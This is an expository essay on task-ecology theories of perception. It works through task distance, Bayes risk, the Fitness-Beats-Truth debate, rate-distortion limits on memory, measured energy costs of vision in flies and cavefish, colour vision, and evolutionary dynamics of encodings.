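The theory starts from a measure of how differently the tasks value two world states. If $f(w)$ is the value of state $w$ on task $f$, and $\mu$ is the task ecology, the *task distance* between two states is the expected squared difference in their values:

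$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\left[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\right]$$

The frog that uses pools for eggs, food and shelter is an example. The table gives the difference in value between pairs of salinity levels for each goal, and the resulting task distances.

| Salinity levels | Eggs | Food | Shelter | Distance, eggs only | Distance, all three goals equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.67 |
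| 0 and 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 and 7 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 54 |

Salinity levels 3 and 7 are equally good for eggs, so a frog that only laid eggs could merge them without loss. For a frog with all three goals, the task distance between them is large, even larger than between levels 0 and 10, the ends of the scale, because task distance measures differences in value rather than salinity.

Two states form a separated pair when their task distance is above zero. If no task distinguishes A from B or B from C, then none distinguishes A from C, so the world states fall into groups whose members have equal values on every task that carries weight. When every pair is separated, each group contains a single state, and Dalla Riva calls the smallest task distance between two different states the *separation margin*, $\delta$. For the frog with three goals, the margin is 1.67.

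### The cost of merging a pair

The Bayes risk depends on how much values vary among the states that share a percept. A standard identity expresses this variance through pairs of states. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are the values of two states drawn independently from the same group, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Z-Z')^2]=2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2]-2\,(\mathbb{E}[Z])^2=2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

so the variance is half the average squared difference. Putting this into the formula for Bayes risk and averaging over tasks gives

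$$R(p)=\sum_x \frac{1}{\pi(C_x)}\sum_{\{w_1,w_2\}\subset C_x}\pi(w_1)\,\pi(w_2)\,\sigma^2(w_1,w_2)$$

As before, $C_x$ is the set of states that produce percept $x$, and $\pi$ gives probabilities. The inner sum counts each merged pair once. The factor of one half disappears because a random draw can produce each pair in either order.

The formula gives the risk of any merging. If the frog's eleven salinity levels are equally likely, merging only levels 3 and 7 gives a risk of 54/22, or about 2.45, while merging only levels 1 and 2 gives a risk of about 0.08. Both encodings have ten percepts and carry the same amount of information about salinity, but the first has over thirty times the risk of the second.

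The main theorem is that the risk is zero exactly when every merged pair of states has a task distance of zero, which is the condition for ecological veridicality. This follows because every state has a positive probability, so every merged pair has a positive weight in the sum, and task distances are never negative, so the terms cannot cancel. To meet the condition, an animal needs at least one percept for each group of equally valued states. With fewer percepts, some loss is unavoidable.

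If every pair is separated and the animal has enough percepts, only a fully veridical encoding has zero risk. Dalla Riva also gives a minimum cost for any other encoding in this case. At least one merged pair appears in the sum, its probabilities are each at least $\pi_{\min}$, the probability of the rarest state, and $\pi(C_x)$ is at most 1. Hence

$$R(p)\ge \pi_{\min}^2\,\delta$$

This bound is much looser than necessary. Take an encoding that merges $w_1$ and $w_2$, perhaps along with other states. Splitting all the other states apart is a refinement, so it cannot raise the risk, and it leaves only the cost of merging that one pair:

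$$\frac{\pi(w_1)\,\pi(w_2)}{\pi(w_1)+\pi(w_2)}\,\sigma^2(w_1,w_2)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\pi_{\min}\,\delta$$

The inequality holds because the fraction is at least half the smaller of the two probabilities. With 1,000 equally likely states, this minimum is 500 times as large as the one in the preprint. It still shrinks as the number of states grows, since a mistake about two rare states seldom matters.

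### Two tasks in a four-state world

Suppose that in the world with states 00, 01, 10 and 11, the tasks are to estimate the first bit and to estimate the second, with equal weight. States 00 and 01 have the same first bit but different second bits, so their task distance is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. No pair of states is closer, so the separation margin is also ½.

An encoding that merges only 00 and 01 gives them a percept that occurs half the time. Its risk is

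$$\frac{\tfrac14\times\tfrac14}{\tfrac12}\times\tfrac12=\tfrac1{16}$$

The preprint's bound is $(1/4)^2 \times 1/2 = 1/32$, half the true loss. The tighter bound equals the true loss, 1/16. If only the first bit matters, the task distance between 00 and 01 is zero, and merging them causes no loss.

| Encoding | Risk, first bit only | Risk, both bits equally |
|---|---|---|
| {00} {01} {10} {11} | 0 | 0 |
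| {00,01} {10} {11} | 0 | 1/16 |
| {00,01} {10,11} | 0 | 1/8 |
| {00,11} {01} {10} | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| {00,01,10,11} | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The third and fourth encodings have the same risk when both bits count, although the third has two percepts and the fourth has three. The fourth merges only 00 and 11, but these states differ on both tasks, so merging them adds as much risk as the third encoding's two merged pairs combined.

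There are 15 ways to group the four states. Four of them have zero risk on the first-bit task alone, but only the fully veridical one has zero risk when the second bit also counts. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, who score answers as right or wrong instead of measuring squared error, found that the same four encodings reach 100% on the first bit and only the fully veridical one reaches 100% on both.

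The task weights determine how much the extra distinction is worth. If the second-bit task has a weight of only 1%, the loss from merging 00 and 01 is 1/800. The tasks still separate the pair, because separation is a yes-or-no property, but the loss is a hundredth of what it would be on a pure second-bit task.

### How distinctions grow as tasks are added

A new task can split groups of equally valued states but can't rejoin states that an existing task distinguishes. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, a follow-up that applies the theory to language models, gives a simple formula for this. If new tasks take a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, then

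$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{added}}$$

Neither term can be negative, so if the old distance was positive and $\alpha<1$, the new distance is positive too. The follow-up also states the result for $\alpha=1$, but then the old tasks have no weight and a distinction can disappear.

Adding a task can reduce the distance between two states. *Between Interface and Truth* says that adding tasks "can only increase" this distance, which contradicts the formula. On the first-bit task alone, 00 and 10 are at distance 1. Adding the second-bit task with equal weight reduces the distance to ½, so the loss from merging them falls from 1/8 to 1/16.

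Whether distinguishing 00 from 10 has become less valuable depends on whether the animal performs the new task in addition to the old one or partly in place of it. If it performs the old task as often as before, merging the two states does the same total harm, and only the average loss per task falls. If the new task replaces half the occasions for the old one, the total harm is halved.

The number of distinctions depends on how the tasks value the states, not on how many tasks there are. A thousand tasks that depend only on the first bit divide the four states into two groups, but a single task on which the states are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 separates every pair, because no two values are tied. Dalla Riva proves that a task normally separates every pair when its values come from a continuous probability distribution, since ties then have probability zero.

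The same is true of the frog's goals. Egg-laying alone divides the eleven salinity levels into six groups. Food and shelter together give nine groups, because levels 1 and 3 have equal values on both tasks, as do levels 7 and 9. Egg-laying and food together separate all eleven levels, so adding shelter makes no further distinctions. A task with only two possible values can at most double the number of groups, so ten such tasks can separate up to 1,024 states.

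Adding tasks that create no new distinctions can still change the penalty for mistakes. In the four-state world, the first two tasks already separate every pair of states. Adding a third task of equal weight, reporting whether the two bits differ, raises the margin from 1/2 to 2/3. If the third task instead gives all four states the same value, the margin falls to 1/3.

Small changes in payoffs can break exact ties, so we can learn little about most continuous quantities from the zero-risk condition alone. Mark and colleagues used a payoff that follows a bell curve centred on 50, for amounts from 1 to 100. Amounts equally far from the peak, such as 49 and 51, have equal payoffs, so the hundred amounts form 51 groups. If the peak moves to 50.3, every tie breaks and an encoding needs 100 percepts to have zero risk.

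An animal that kept the old 51 percepts would hardly be worse off. If the payoff at the peak is 100 points and all amounts are equally likely, its Bayes risk is about 0.4 and the variance of the payoff is about 1,100, so it would still capture 99.96% of the variation in payoff despite merging 49 separated pairs. Under the theorem, this encoding fails to be ecologically veridical even though the loss is so small, so the size of the loss matters more than the classification.

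### Estimating values and choosing actions

In the theory, an animal's score depends on how accurately it estimates values, but selection acts on what the animal does. An animal with few possible actions often needs fewer distinctions than the theorem requires.

Suppose the four states are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and the animal must decide whether to give up 1.5 points to collect the reward. Two percepts, {00,01} and {10,11}, are enough for it to decide correctly every time. The encoding still has a Bayes risk of 1/4, because the animal cannot tell a reward of 2 from a reward of 3.

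The animal that regulates its salt level by eating salt, drinking or waiting is a larger example. Three percepts are enough for it to choose the best action at all eleven levels. But no two levels have the same values for all three actions, so zero risk would require eleven percepts.

Dalla Riva points out that the zero-risk theorem holds for any *strictly proper* scoring rule, not just squared error. Under such a rule, an honest estimate has a better expected score than any other. The follow-up proves the theorem for forecasts with a logarithmic score, where the forecaster gives each outcome a probability and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Merging states then raises the expected penalty by exactly the information about the outcome that the percept has lost. When the two bits in the four-state world matter equally, merging 00 and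 01 raises the average penalty by a quarter of a bit.

This general result does not hold for most payoffs from action. An animal that collects any reward worth more than 1.5 points gets the same payoff whether it estimates the reward at 2 or 3. The payoff therefore doesn't penalise the inaccurate estimate, so it is not a strictly proper score.

When actions are scored, states can share a percept without loss if, on each task, one action is best for all of them. Unlike equality of value, this relation isn't transitive. At salt level 4, waiting and eating salt are both worth 9 points. Level 4 can therefore share a percept with level 3, where the animal should eat, or with level 5, where it should wait, but levels 3 and 5 can't share one. Several groupings are equally good, whereas Dalla Riva's theorem gives a single coarsest grouping for each task ecology.

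Differences in an animal's estimates matter more to its actions when it compares options. A frog that merges levels 1 and 2 will choose the worse feeding pool half the time when one pool is at level 1 and the other is at level 2. Small differences in value can affect this choice even though the frog has only two actions.

Dalla Riva argues that when some errors are catastrophic, as with a smoke detector, the difference in harm between errors can only increase the fitness lost by merging the relevant states. But this loss has a ceiling. In the earlier example of the snake and the hosepipe, a person who can't tell them apart does best to jump every time, which reduces fitness by 1. A person who can tell them apart jumps only for snakes, which make up 5% of cases, and loses 0.05 on average, so merging the two reduces fitness by a further 0.95. A snake bite that did ten times as much harm would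 not change this figure, because the person who can't tell them apart already jumps every time.

The task distance also assumes that the animal knows its current task. In the four-state world with both bits equally important, states 01 and 10 are at distance 1 because they differ on both tasks. But an animal that doesn't know which bit matters can do no better than estimate ½ in either state, so it gains nothing from telling them apart. The task distance measures the value of a distinction to an animal whose readout changes with the task, and an animal with one fixed response to each percept may have no use for that distinction.

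The theory also assumes that a world state always produces the same percept. Real senses are noisy, so two states that differ greatly in value may produce overlapping signals. The theorem gives the advantage of distinguishing them perfectly, but not how much of that advantage a noisy sense organ could achieve.

### Distinctions without order

The pairwise formula depends only on which states share a percept, so an encoding can be uniquely best only up to relabelling of its percepts.

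There are almost 40 million ways to assign the frog's eleven percepts to eleven salinity levels, one to each, and all of them have zero risk. Only two put the percepts in the order of the levels, one ascending and one descending.

The only structure the theorem guarantees is that separated states have different percepts. An encoding can meet that condition while preserving none of the order or symmetry that the structure theorems of Prakash, Fields and colleagues concern, so the theorem does not support structure preservation. Dalla Riva describes the theory as a reversal of those theorems and writes that pressure from many tasks "restores exactly the structure the task ecology demands".

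Task distance has a geometry. If each state is a point whose coordinates are its values on the tasks, each scaled by the square root of that task's weight, then the task distance between two states is the square of the ordinary distance between their points. But an animal with enough percepts can ignore this geometry. It has to give different percepts to states that the tasks distinguish, but it gains nothing by giving similar percepts to states with similar values.

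### The claim to recover Fitness-Beats-Truth

Dalla Riva treats the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem as the case with only one task, where an interface encoding that groups states by value outcompetes an encoding that distinguishes every state.

If an animal faces a single task, an interface encoding, which groups states of equal value, has zero risk, but so does an encoding that gives every state its own percept. The theory therefore gives neither an advantage. Dalla Riva concedes this in an appendix, and suggests that the interface encoding wins because of how mutations spread among equally fit encodings. Prakash and colleagues argue instead that their Fitness-only strategy earns a strictly higher payoff, and their proof doesn't involve mutation.

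The Fitness-only and Truth strategies share one encoding and differ only in their readouts. Dalla Riva's theory pairs every encoding with its best readout, so the Truth strategy never appears in it.

With a single task, selection for lower risk favours neither distinguishing nor merging states that are tied on that task. The first-bit task has four zero-risk encodings, with between two and four percepts, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. In the follow-up, Dalla Riva singles out the coarsest zero-loss encoding by adding a separate preference for simplicity.

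Even with that preference, an interface encoding for a single task merges states only if some of them have tied values.

### The charge of circularity

An obvious objection is that the theory assumes its conclusion. It defines two states as separated if they differ in value, then proves that an animal that has to estimate those values must distinguish them.

Dalla Riva replies that the theorem is conditional. Whether an ecology separates two states is a fact about the environment that researchers have to measure before they can use the theorem to make predictions about perception, just as physicists have to measure masses before they can use Newton's laws to predict motion.

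This answers the charge that the argument is circular. The zero-risk result still nearly restates what it means to estimate a value without error, much as the central inequality in Fitness-Beats-Truth nearly restates what it means to maximise payoff. The pairwise formula is more informative because it shows how much each merged pair raises the risk, how the increases from several pairs combine, and why two encodings with the same number of percepts can differ so much.

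The reply also works only if researchers can identify an animal's tasks independently of what it perceives. Inferring that some task must distinguish two pools because a frog responds to them differently would be circular. A researcher could instead raise eggs at each pool's salinity, count the survivors, and only then test which salinities the adults can tell apart.

Such an experiment could count against the theory only if the adults merged two salinities with very different effects. That would be evidence against the claim that selection preserves the distinctions an ecology requires. Distinguishing two salinities with identical effects on every task would be consistent with the theorem, which allows animals to make useless distinctions. A defender could still explain the merging by saying that the frog had too few percepts or that the necessary mutation had never occurred, so a convincing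 test would have to rule out both explanations.

Measuring the task ecology is harder still when animals change it themselves. Dalla Riva treats the tasks as given, but acknowledges that organisms partly construct their environments and so influence which tasks their descendants face. The theorem still applies to the tasks that exist at any one time. But if an animal starts feeding in a new way because it can already distinguish two foods, the distinction came before the task that now makes it valuable. The task ecology can then explain why selection maintains the distinction, but not how it first arose.

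## Limited capacity and the cost of making distinctions

If an animal's tasks distinguish more groups of states than it has percepts, it must merge some states that differ in value. Dalla Riva shows that the best encoding is then the grouping with the lowest Bayes risk among those that fit the capacity. Finding it resembles the standard statistical problem of sorting data points into a fixed number of clusters with as little spread as possible within each. Here the spread is in the states' values, and frequent or important tasks count for more.

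Suppose an animal in the four-state world has two percepts, and the first-bit and second-bit tasks matter equally. States that differ in one bit are then at task distance ½, and states that differ in both are at distance 1. The pairwise formula gives the risk of each kind of two-percept encoding.

| Encoding | Merged pairs | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| {00,01} {10,11} | Two at distance ½ | 1/8 |
| {00,01,10} {11} | Two at distance ½, one at distance 1 | 1/6 |
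| {00,11} {01,10} | Two at distance 1 | 1/4 |

The last encoding carries a full bit, which shows whether the two bits of the state differ, but this helps with neither task. Its risk is therefore 1/4, the same as merging all four states.

If the first-bit task has weight $w$ and the second-bit task has weight $1-w$, the risk of {00,01} {10,11} is $(1-w)/4$ and the risk of {00,10} {01,11} is $w/4$. The animal should therefore keep the bit whose task has more weight. The uneven encoding {00,01,10} {11} has a risk of 1/6 whatever the weights. It is never the best, because one of the other two always has a risk of 1/8 or less.

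This ranking depends on using squared error. If answers are scored as right or wrong and the tasks matter equally, {00,01} {10,11} and the uneven encoding tie, both averaging 75% correct.

Each extra percept usually helps less than the one before. For the frog that uses pools equally for eggs, food and shelter, the risk is 14.6 when one percept covers all eleven salinity levels. Two percepts, for levels 0–5 and 6–10, reduce the risk to 6.0, and three, for levels 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10, reduce it to 2.6. The frog needs eleven percepts, one for each level, to reduce it to zero.

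Dalla Riva expects a raptor that lives mainly by hunting to distinguish movements finely but the textures of stationary objects poorly. His simulations only weakly support this idea. When he made one region of the world up to 100 times as important as another, evolving encodings tended to assign more percepts to the more important region, but the effect was small and the error bars mostly overlapped.

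His theory takes the number of percepts as given. Working out how many are worth having requires weighing the harm from merging states against the resources needed to tell them apart.

### Memory needs in a growing world

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes this trade-off. The *distortion* is the average harm from errors, and the *rate* is the number of bits that percepts carry about the world. For each tolerable level of harm $D$, the theory gives the lowest possible rate:

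$$R(D)=\min_{\mathbb{E}[d]\le D} I(W;X)$$

Here $d$ is the harm from responding to one state as if it were another, and $I(W;X)$ is the information that percept $X$ carries about world state $W$. An animal that must always name the first bit correctly needs one bit of information, but if it may be wrong one time in ten, a noisy encoding that carries about 0.53 bits is enough.

Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, used this theory to study how an organism's memory needs grow with the number of states in its world. Their model has $N$ equally likely states and randomly assigns a harm to each possible confusion between them, so some mistakes are worse than others. For example, mistaking a tiger for a bush may be deadly, while mistaking it for a lion may do no harm.

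In the low-fidelity regime, the rate levels off as the world grows. To see why, suppose the harms of mistaking one state for another are independent draws from an exponential distribution with an average of 100. An animal has 100 percepts, each suited to one particular state, and it assigns every other state to whichever percept does the least harm. The smallest of 100 such draws averages 1, so the animal's errors do about 1% of the harm of random guessing, whether the world has a thousand states or a billion.

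A choice among 100 percepts carries at most about 6.6 bits. Marzen and DeDeo get the same limit by counting acceptable substitutes. If a fixed share of states can replace any given state with little harm, the number of substitutes grows in proportion to the number of states. Reducing the tolerated harm to 0.1% of the harm of guessing raises the limit to 10 bits. An efficient encoding can need fewer bits than these limits allow. In their simulations, one with a 1% tolerance reduced hundreds of states to the equivalent of a few dozen percepts.

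Very harmful confusions do not change this result as long as harmless ones remain common. The rate still levelled off in simulations with occasional enormous harms, because an efficient encoding avoids merging pairs of states that are very harmful to confuse.

The *high-fidelity regime* begins when every confusion does at least some minimum harm, $d_{\min}$, and the organism must keep its average harm below that minimum. If the tolerated average is half of $d_{\min}$, the organism can be wrong at most half the time, so it must often identify the exact state. For large worlds, the rate is then at least about

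$$R(D)\ge\left(1-\frac{D}{d_{\min}}\right)\log_2 N$$

In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of states adds about 1.7 bits to the minimum.

Memory needs therefore stay constant only if the number of harmless substitutes grows as the world does. If an animal's habitat gained a thousand new plants and each needed a different response, the argument would fail. Marzen and DeDeo show that the harms can be somewhat correlated, as long as the number of substitutes still grows in proportion to the number of states.

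The high-fidelity regime also depends on what kinds of states are added to the world. Dividing a temperature scale more finely adds states, but neighbouring states require almost the same response, so $d_{\min}$ shrinks towards zero. It eventually falls below any fixed tolerance, and memory needs level off. The regime applies to worlds that gain distinct kinds of things, such as new species of prey.

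Marzen and DeDeo then add the harm from errors to the resource demands of processing information. As evolution makes processing more efficient, organisms can make fewer errors. But once the average harm falls below $d_{\min}$, further accuracy takes more and more resources as the number of states in the world grows. They predict that organisms in such a world will be "poised" near this threshold, barely able to make the least important distinctions.

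They apply this to harmless species that imitate toxic ones. A predator has little reason to tell two equally toxic species apart, so a mimic may need to resemble a toxic species only about as closely as toxic species resemble each other. A greater number of toxic species should therefore allow less accurate mimicry. They do not test this prediction.

### Counting every encoding of four states

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared all 15 encodings that group the four states into percepts. One encoding uses a single percept, seven use two, six use three and one uses four. The three tasks were to identify the first bit, identify the second bit and say whether the bits differ. Seven scoring rules covered each task alone, each pair of tasks and all three together.

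They counted how often the encoding with less information had the higher score. The answer depends on what counts as a separate comparison.

| What they compared | Less information scores higher | More information scores higher | Share won by less information, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of encodings once | 60 | 296 | 17% |
| Each pair of agents, with the best readout | 7,344 | 51,891 | 12% |
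| One encoding replaced by another, with the readout fixed | 792 | 792 | 50% |

The second row counts each encoding once for every combination of sensory filter and spare capacity an agent could have with it. The encoding that merges everything works with any filter and any capacity, so it accounts for 60 of the 181 agents. It has the least information and never scores higher than another encoding, so counting it this often lowers the share won by encodings with less information.

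The last row splits evenly because, for every readout, the count includes another that gives the opposite answer in every state. Reversing all the answers turns a score of 75% into 25%, so each win for the encoding with less information has a matching win for the one with more.

When tasks are combined, a single readout has to serve all of them. If the first and second bits both count, even an agent that distinguishes all four states scores only 75%, because in states 01 and 10 the two tasks have different correct answers and the agent can give only one. Most of this debate concerns animals that know their current task, so the results for single tasks are more relevant.

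In the published single-task scores, the encoding with less information scores higher in 36 of 315 comparisons, and the one with more information scores higher in 138. In 12 of the 36, an encoding with two well-placed percepts beats one with three badly placed percepts. In the other 24, an encoding that divides the states unevenly beats one that keeps a whole bit irrelevant to the task. For example, on the first-bit task, {00,01,10} {11} scores 75% with 0.81 bits, while {00,10} {01,11}, which keeps only the second bit, scores 50% with one bit.

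These shares don't estimate how often less information helps a real animal, because natural selection does not choose encodings evenly from a list and animals do not face these three tasks equally often. But the census shows that both outcomes occur even when information carries no penalty and every encoding has its best readout.

### The break-even price

When distinctions use up resources, an encoding that keeps fewer of them can win even if its score is lower. Let $V$ be an encoding's payoff, $C$ the amount of a resource it uses and $\lambda$ the price of one unit of that resource, measured in payoff. The encoding's net performance is $V-\lambda C$. Two encodings are equally good when

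$$V_1-\lambda C_1=V_2-\lambda C_2$$

Rearranging this gives the break-even price, which is the difference in payoff divided by the difference in resources:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{V_1-V_2}{C_1-C_2}$$

If the encoding with the higher payoff also uses more of the resource, it wins below this price and loses above it.

In the first-bit task, an animal that merges all four states scores 0.5 and uses no information. One that distinguishes {00,01} from {10,11} scores 1 and uses one bit. The two do equally well overall if each bit used subtracts (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0) = 0.5 units from the payoff, and the second does better if each bit subtracts less. Distinguishing all four states uses a second bit but leaves the score at 1, so the second bit lowers the net payoff if using a bit subtracts anything at all.

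| Encoding | Bits | Score | Net at price 0.2 | Net at price 0.4 | Net at price 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four merged | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {00,01,10} {11} | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| {00,01} {10,11} | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All four separate | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

When the price is below about 0.31, the uneven encoding in the second row does better than merging everything, but the one-bit encoding does better than both.

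The second bit becomes valuable if the task that depends on it also matters. When both tasks count equally and the animal knows which one it faces, distinguishing all four states is best if each bit used lowers the animal's score by less than about 0.21. Between 0.21 and 0.31, the uneven encoding is best. Before the deduction for information, its average score is 75%, the same as for an encoding that keeps one whole bit, but it uses less information. Above 0.31, merging all four states is best.

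These thresholds also depend on which resource is scarce. If the penalty applies to each percept after the first instead of to each bit, the uneven encoding loses its advantage, because it and the other encoding both have two percepts. All four percepts are worth having when the penalty is below 0.125 per extra percept, and two are worth having when it is between 0.125 and 0.25.

The threshold of 0.5 for the first-bit task assumes that a state always produces the same percept. If percepts can be noisy, an animal can acquire a fraction of a bit. A percept that matches the first bit 80% of the time carries about 0.28 bits. If each bit reduces the payoff by 0.5, this percept leaves the animal with 0.8 − 0.14 = 0.66, more than the 0.5 it gets with either no information or a whole bit. In this simple model, some information is worth having however large the penalty per bit, because doing slightly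 better than chance takes very little information. But noise doesn't reduce the penalty if it comes from maintaining the percepts themselves.

### The energy cost of a fly's vision

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues used hypothetical penalties for making distinctions, but biologists have measured some of the energy that real senses use. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded voltages from light-sensitive cells in the eyes of four fly species. They flickered a light at random and calculated each cell's information rate from its signal-to-noise ratio. They estimated its energy use from its voltage and electrical resistance. For the blowfly, this estimate was close to an independent one based on the retina's oxygen consumption.

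In bright light, the cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* transmitted about 200 bits per second, and those of two larger, more active flies transmitted about 1,000. Transmitting five times as much information took about 25 times as much energy. Even at the same information rate, the larger flies' cells used about ten times as much energy as the fruit fly's.

The cells also use energy in complete darkness. Staying ready to respond takes about 20% of the energy they use in daylight, and in the blowfly this amounts to about 2% of the whole animal's resting metabolism.

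The constant penalty per bit that the 2010 simulations assumed for perception therefore fits these cells poorly. Within one cell, the energy used per bit falls as the light gets brighter, because the cell's fixed energy use is spread over more bits. Between species, cells with higher maximum information rates use more energy per bit. Maintaining unused capacity thus takes a particularly large amount of energy, and Niven and colleagues argue that selection should reduce performance to the minimum that an animal's behaviour requires.

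The researchers' measurements do not show which distinctions an animal should give up, because a cell can transmit more bits per second by responding faster or with less noise while the eye still merges the same colours. They also measured energy rather than offspring, so they could not calculate how much energy an animal can use to make a distinction before it leaves fewer offspring than it would without it.

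*Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* cites an experiment by Kotrschal and colleagues in which guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring. This suggests that larger brains can reduce reproduction, but brain size is only a crude guide to how many distinctions an animal makes. Space inside an eye is also limited, and room taken up by light-sensitive cells is not available for lenses. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* therefore uses volume as a measure of investment.

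### Eye loss in cavefish

The Mexican tetra is a small freshwater fish with a sighted form in surface rivers and eyeless forms in caves. In total darkness, eyes make no useful distinctions, so selection favours losing vision if it has any drawback, however small.

In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) measured the energy used by the eyes and the optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes vision. They calculated that vision takes 15% of resting metabolism in a fish weighing 1 gram and 5% in one weighing 8.5 grams, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. Losing their eyes would therefore save young fish the largest share of their energy.

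But a large saving does not prove that selection removed the eyes. Animals in a dark cave can't use their eyes, so mutations that damage them can accumulate by chance. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, review the evidence and conclude that selection and neutral mutation probably both contributed. They criticise many studies for testing only one of the two.

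Their review also suggests that cavefish are unlikely to save enough energy by not growing eyes to explain the loss, but might do so by not maintaining them as adults. Cavefish embryos still begin to form eyes, which then degenerate, and cells in the retina continue to multiply even as others die. A gene that reduces the eyes may also improve another sense, in which case selection could favour the gene even if losing the eyes saved no energy.

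Smaller eyes do not seem to help young fish catch food. In *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) crossed surface fish with cavefish and tested their second-generation offspring in the dark. Those with reduced eyes were no better at catching prey. Eye loss could still benefit a fish by reducing the amount of food it needs, even if it catches no more.

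The cavefish also save energy in ways unrelated to vision. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that fish from one cave used 27% less energy than surface fish because their metabolism did not rise and fall over the day. This fits the idea that food shortage has shaped these fish, but it is not evidence about their eyes.

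A cave-dwelling electric fish has lost its eyes but still senses its surroundings with electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of such a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* concludes that food must be plentiful enough to support this, and that the fish probably lost its eyes without strong selection to save energy. That inference against the energy explanation is weak, because an electric sense works in the dark and eyes do not. An animal can benefit from spending a lot of energy on a useful sense while saving a smaller amount by losing a useless one. Plentiful food would make that saving less valuable, but not worthless.

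Eye loss is also poor evidence for interface theory over its rivals. In a dark cave, no task depends on visual distinctions, so an ecologically veridical encoding can also drop them all.

### Colour vision

Human colour vision merges very many physically different lights, yet people rely on it every day. The eye has three types of cone, the cells that provide colour vision in daylight. Each type absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, but its response depends only on how much light it absorbs in total. Two lights therefore look the same whenever they produce the same three responses.

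A pure yellow light of about 589 nanometres can look the same as a suitable mixture of red and green light. An instrument that measures a light's intensity every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 records 31 numbers, while the eye's three types of cone reduce the same light to three. The measured spectrum can therefore change in 28 independent ways without changing the light's colour, as long as no intensity becomes negative.

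This shows that a sense can be useful while discarding most of the physical detail that reaches it, but not that colour vision groups lights by payoff. The cones merge two lights when they absorb the same amounts of both, so a ripe fruit and a poisonous one would look the same if their spectra happened to match in this way. Selection can change which lights match by shifting the cones' sensitivities, but it cannot assign each light to a percept separately, as it can in the models of encodings.

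In practice, the loss is also smaller than the count of 28 suggests. Most natural surfaces reflect neighbouring wavelengths in similar amounts, so three broad measurements capture much of the difference between them. Perfect matches between different spectra are easier to produce with coloured lamps than to find among leaves and fruit.

Many birds have four cone types, so three is not a physical limit either. A fourth type could distinguish some lights that look the same to humans, but the fact that they look the same does not explain why humans lack one. The extra distinctions might be of little use to humans, the extra cells might take up space that the eye needs for fine detail, or the necessary mutations might never have spread. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to measure the benefits and drawbacks of the extra distinctions.

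## Whether an evolving population reaches the best encoding

Evolution may never reach the best encoding for a set of tasks. The necessary mutations may not occur, or later mutations may destroy the encoding as fast as selection spreads it. Dalla Riva treats this as a separate question and models a population in which each offspring inherits its parent's encoding, with occasional changes.

In each generation, every agent faces the same $T$ tasks, drawn at random from the task ecology. For each task, an agent earns a fixed amount $C$ minus the Bayes risk of its encoding. The expected fitness of encoding $p$ is therefore

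$$W(p)=T\,(C-R(p))$$

Agents reproduce in proportion to their fitness, which does not depend on the other encodings in the population.

### How selection lowers mean risk

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait over one generation into a part due to selection among parents and a part due to differences between parents and their offspring. Dalla Riva applies the equation to Bayes risk.

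Under the replicator dynamics, an encoding with share $x_i$ and risk $R_i$ moves to a share of $x_i(C-R_i)/(C-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the mean risk. Averaging risk with these new shares and subtracting the old mean gives the effect of selection:

$$\Delta\bar R=-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{C-\bar R}$$

Whenever agents differ in risk, the variance is positive, so selection lowers mean risk. The number of tasks per generation, $T$, cancels out and so does not affect the expected change.

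In the four-state world with both bits equally important, merging 00 and 01 gives a risk of 1/16. Suppose that $C$ is 1, half the population merges these two states, and the other half is fully veridical, merging nothing. In one generation, the veridical share grows from 50% to 51.6%, and mean risk falls from 0.03125 to 0.03024.

Mutation can raise mean risk again. If every agent already has the best encoding, selection has no differences to act on, and any harmful mutation raises mean risk. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to show that mean fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low. The equation also covers only one generation, so it does not determine where a population will end up.

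### Repeated selection and mutation

To follow the population further, Dalla Riva repeats a two-part step. Selection changes the shares as before, and mutation then moves some offspring to other encodings:

$$x'_q=\frac{1}{\bar W}\sum_p x_p\,W(p)\,Q(p\to q)$$

Here $Q(p\to q)$ is the probability that a parent with encoding $p$ has an offspring with encoding $q$, and $\bar W$ is mean fitness. If mutation can eventually turn any encoding into any other, then under mild conditions the population settles into the same mix of encodings whatever mix it starts with. When mutation is rare, almost all of the population ends up with the best encoding.

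However, development may rule out some mutations because the animals that carry them die before breeding. The encodings can then fall into groups that no viable mutation connects. Dalla Riva illustrates this with two such groups and another encoding that can mutate into either. A population that begins with that encoding ends up in the better group, but one that begins in the worse group stays there permanently, with a higher risk.

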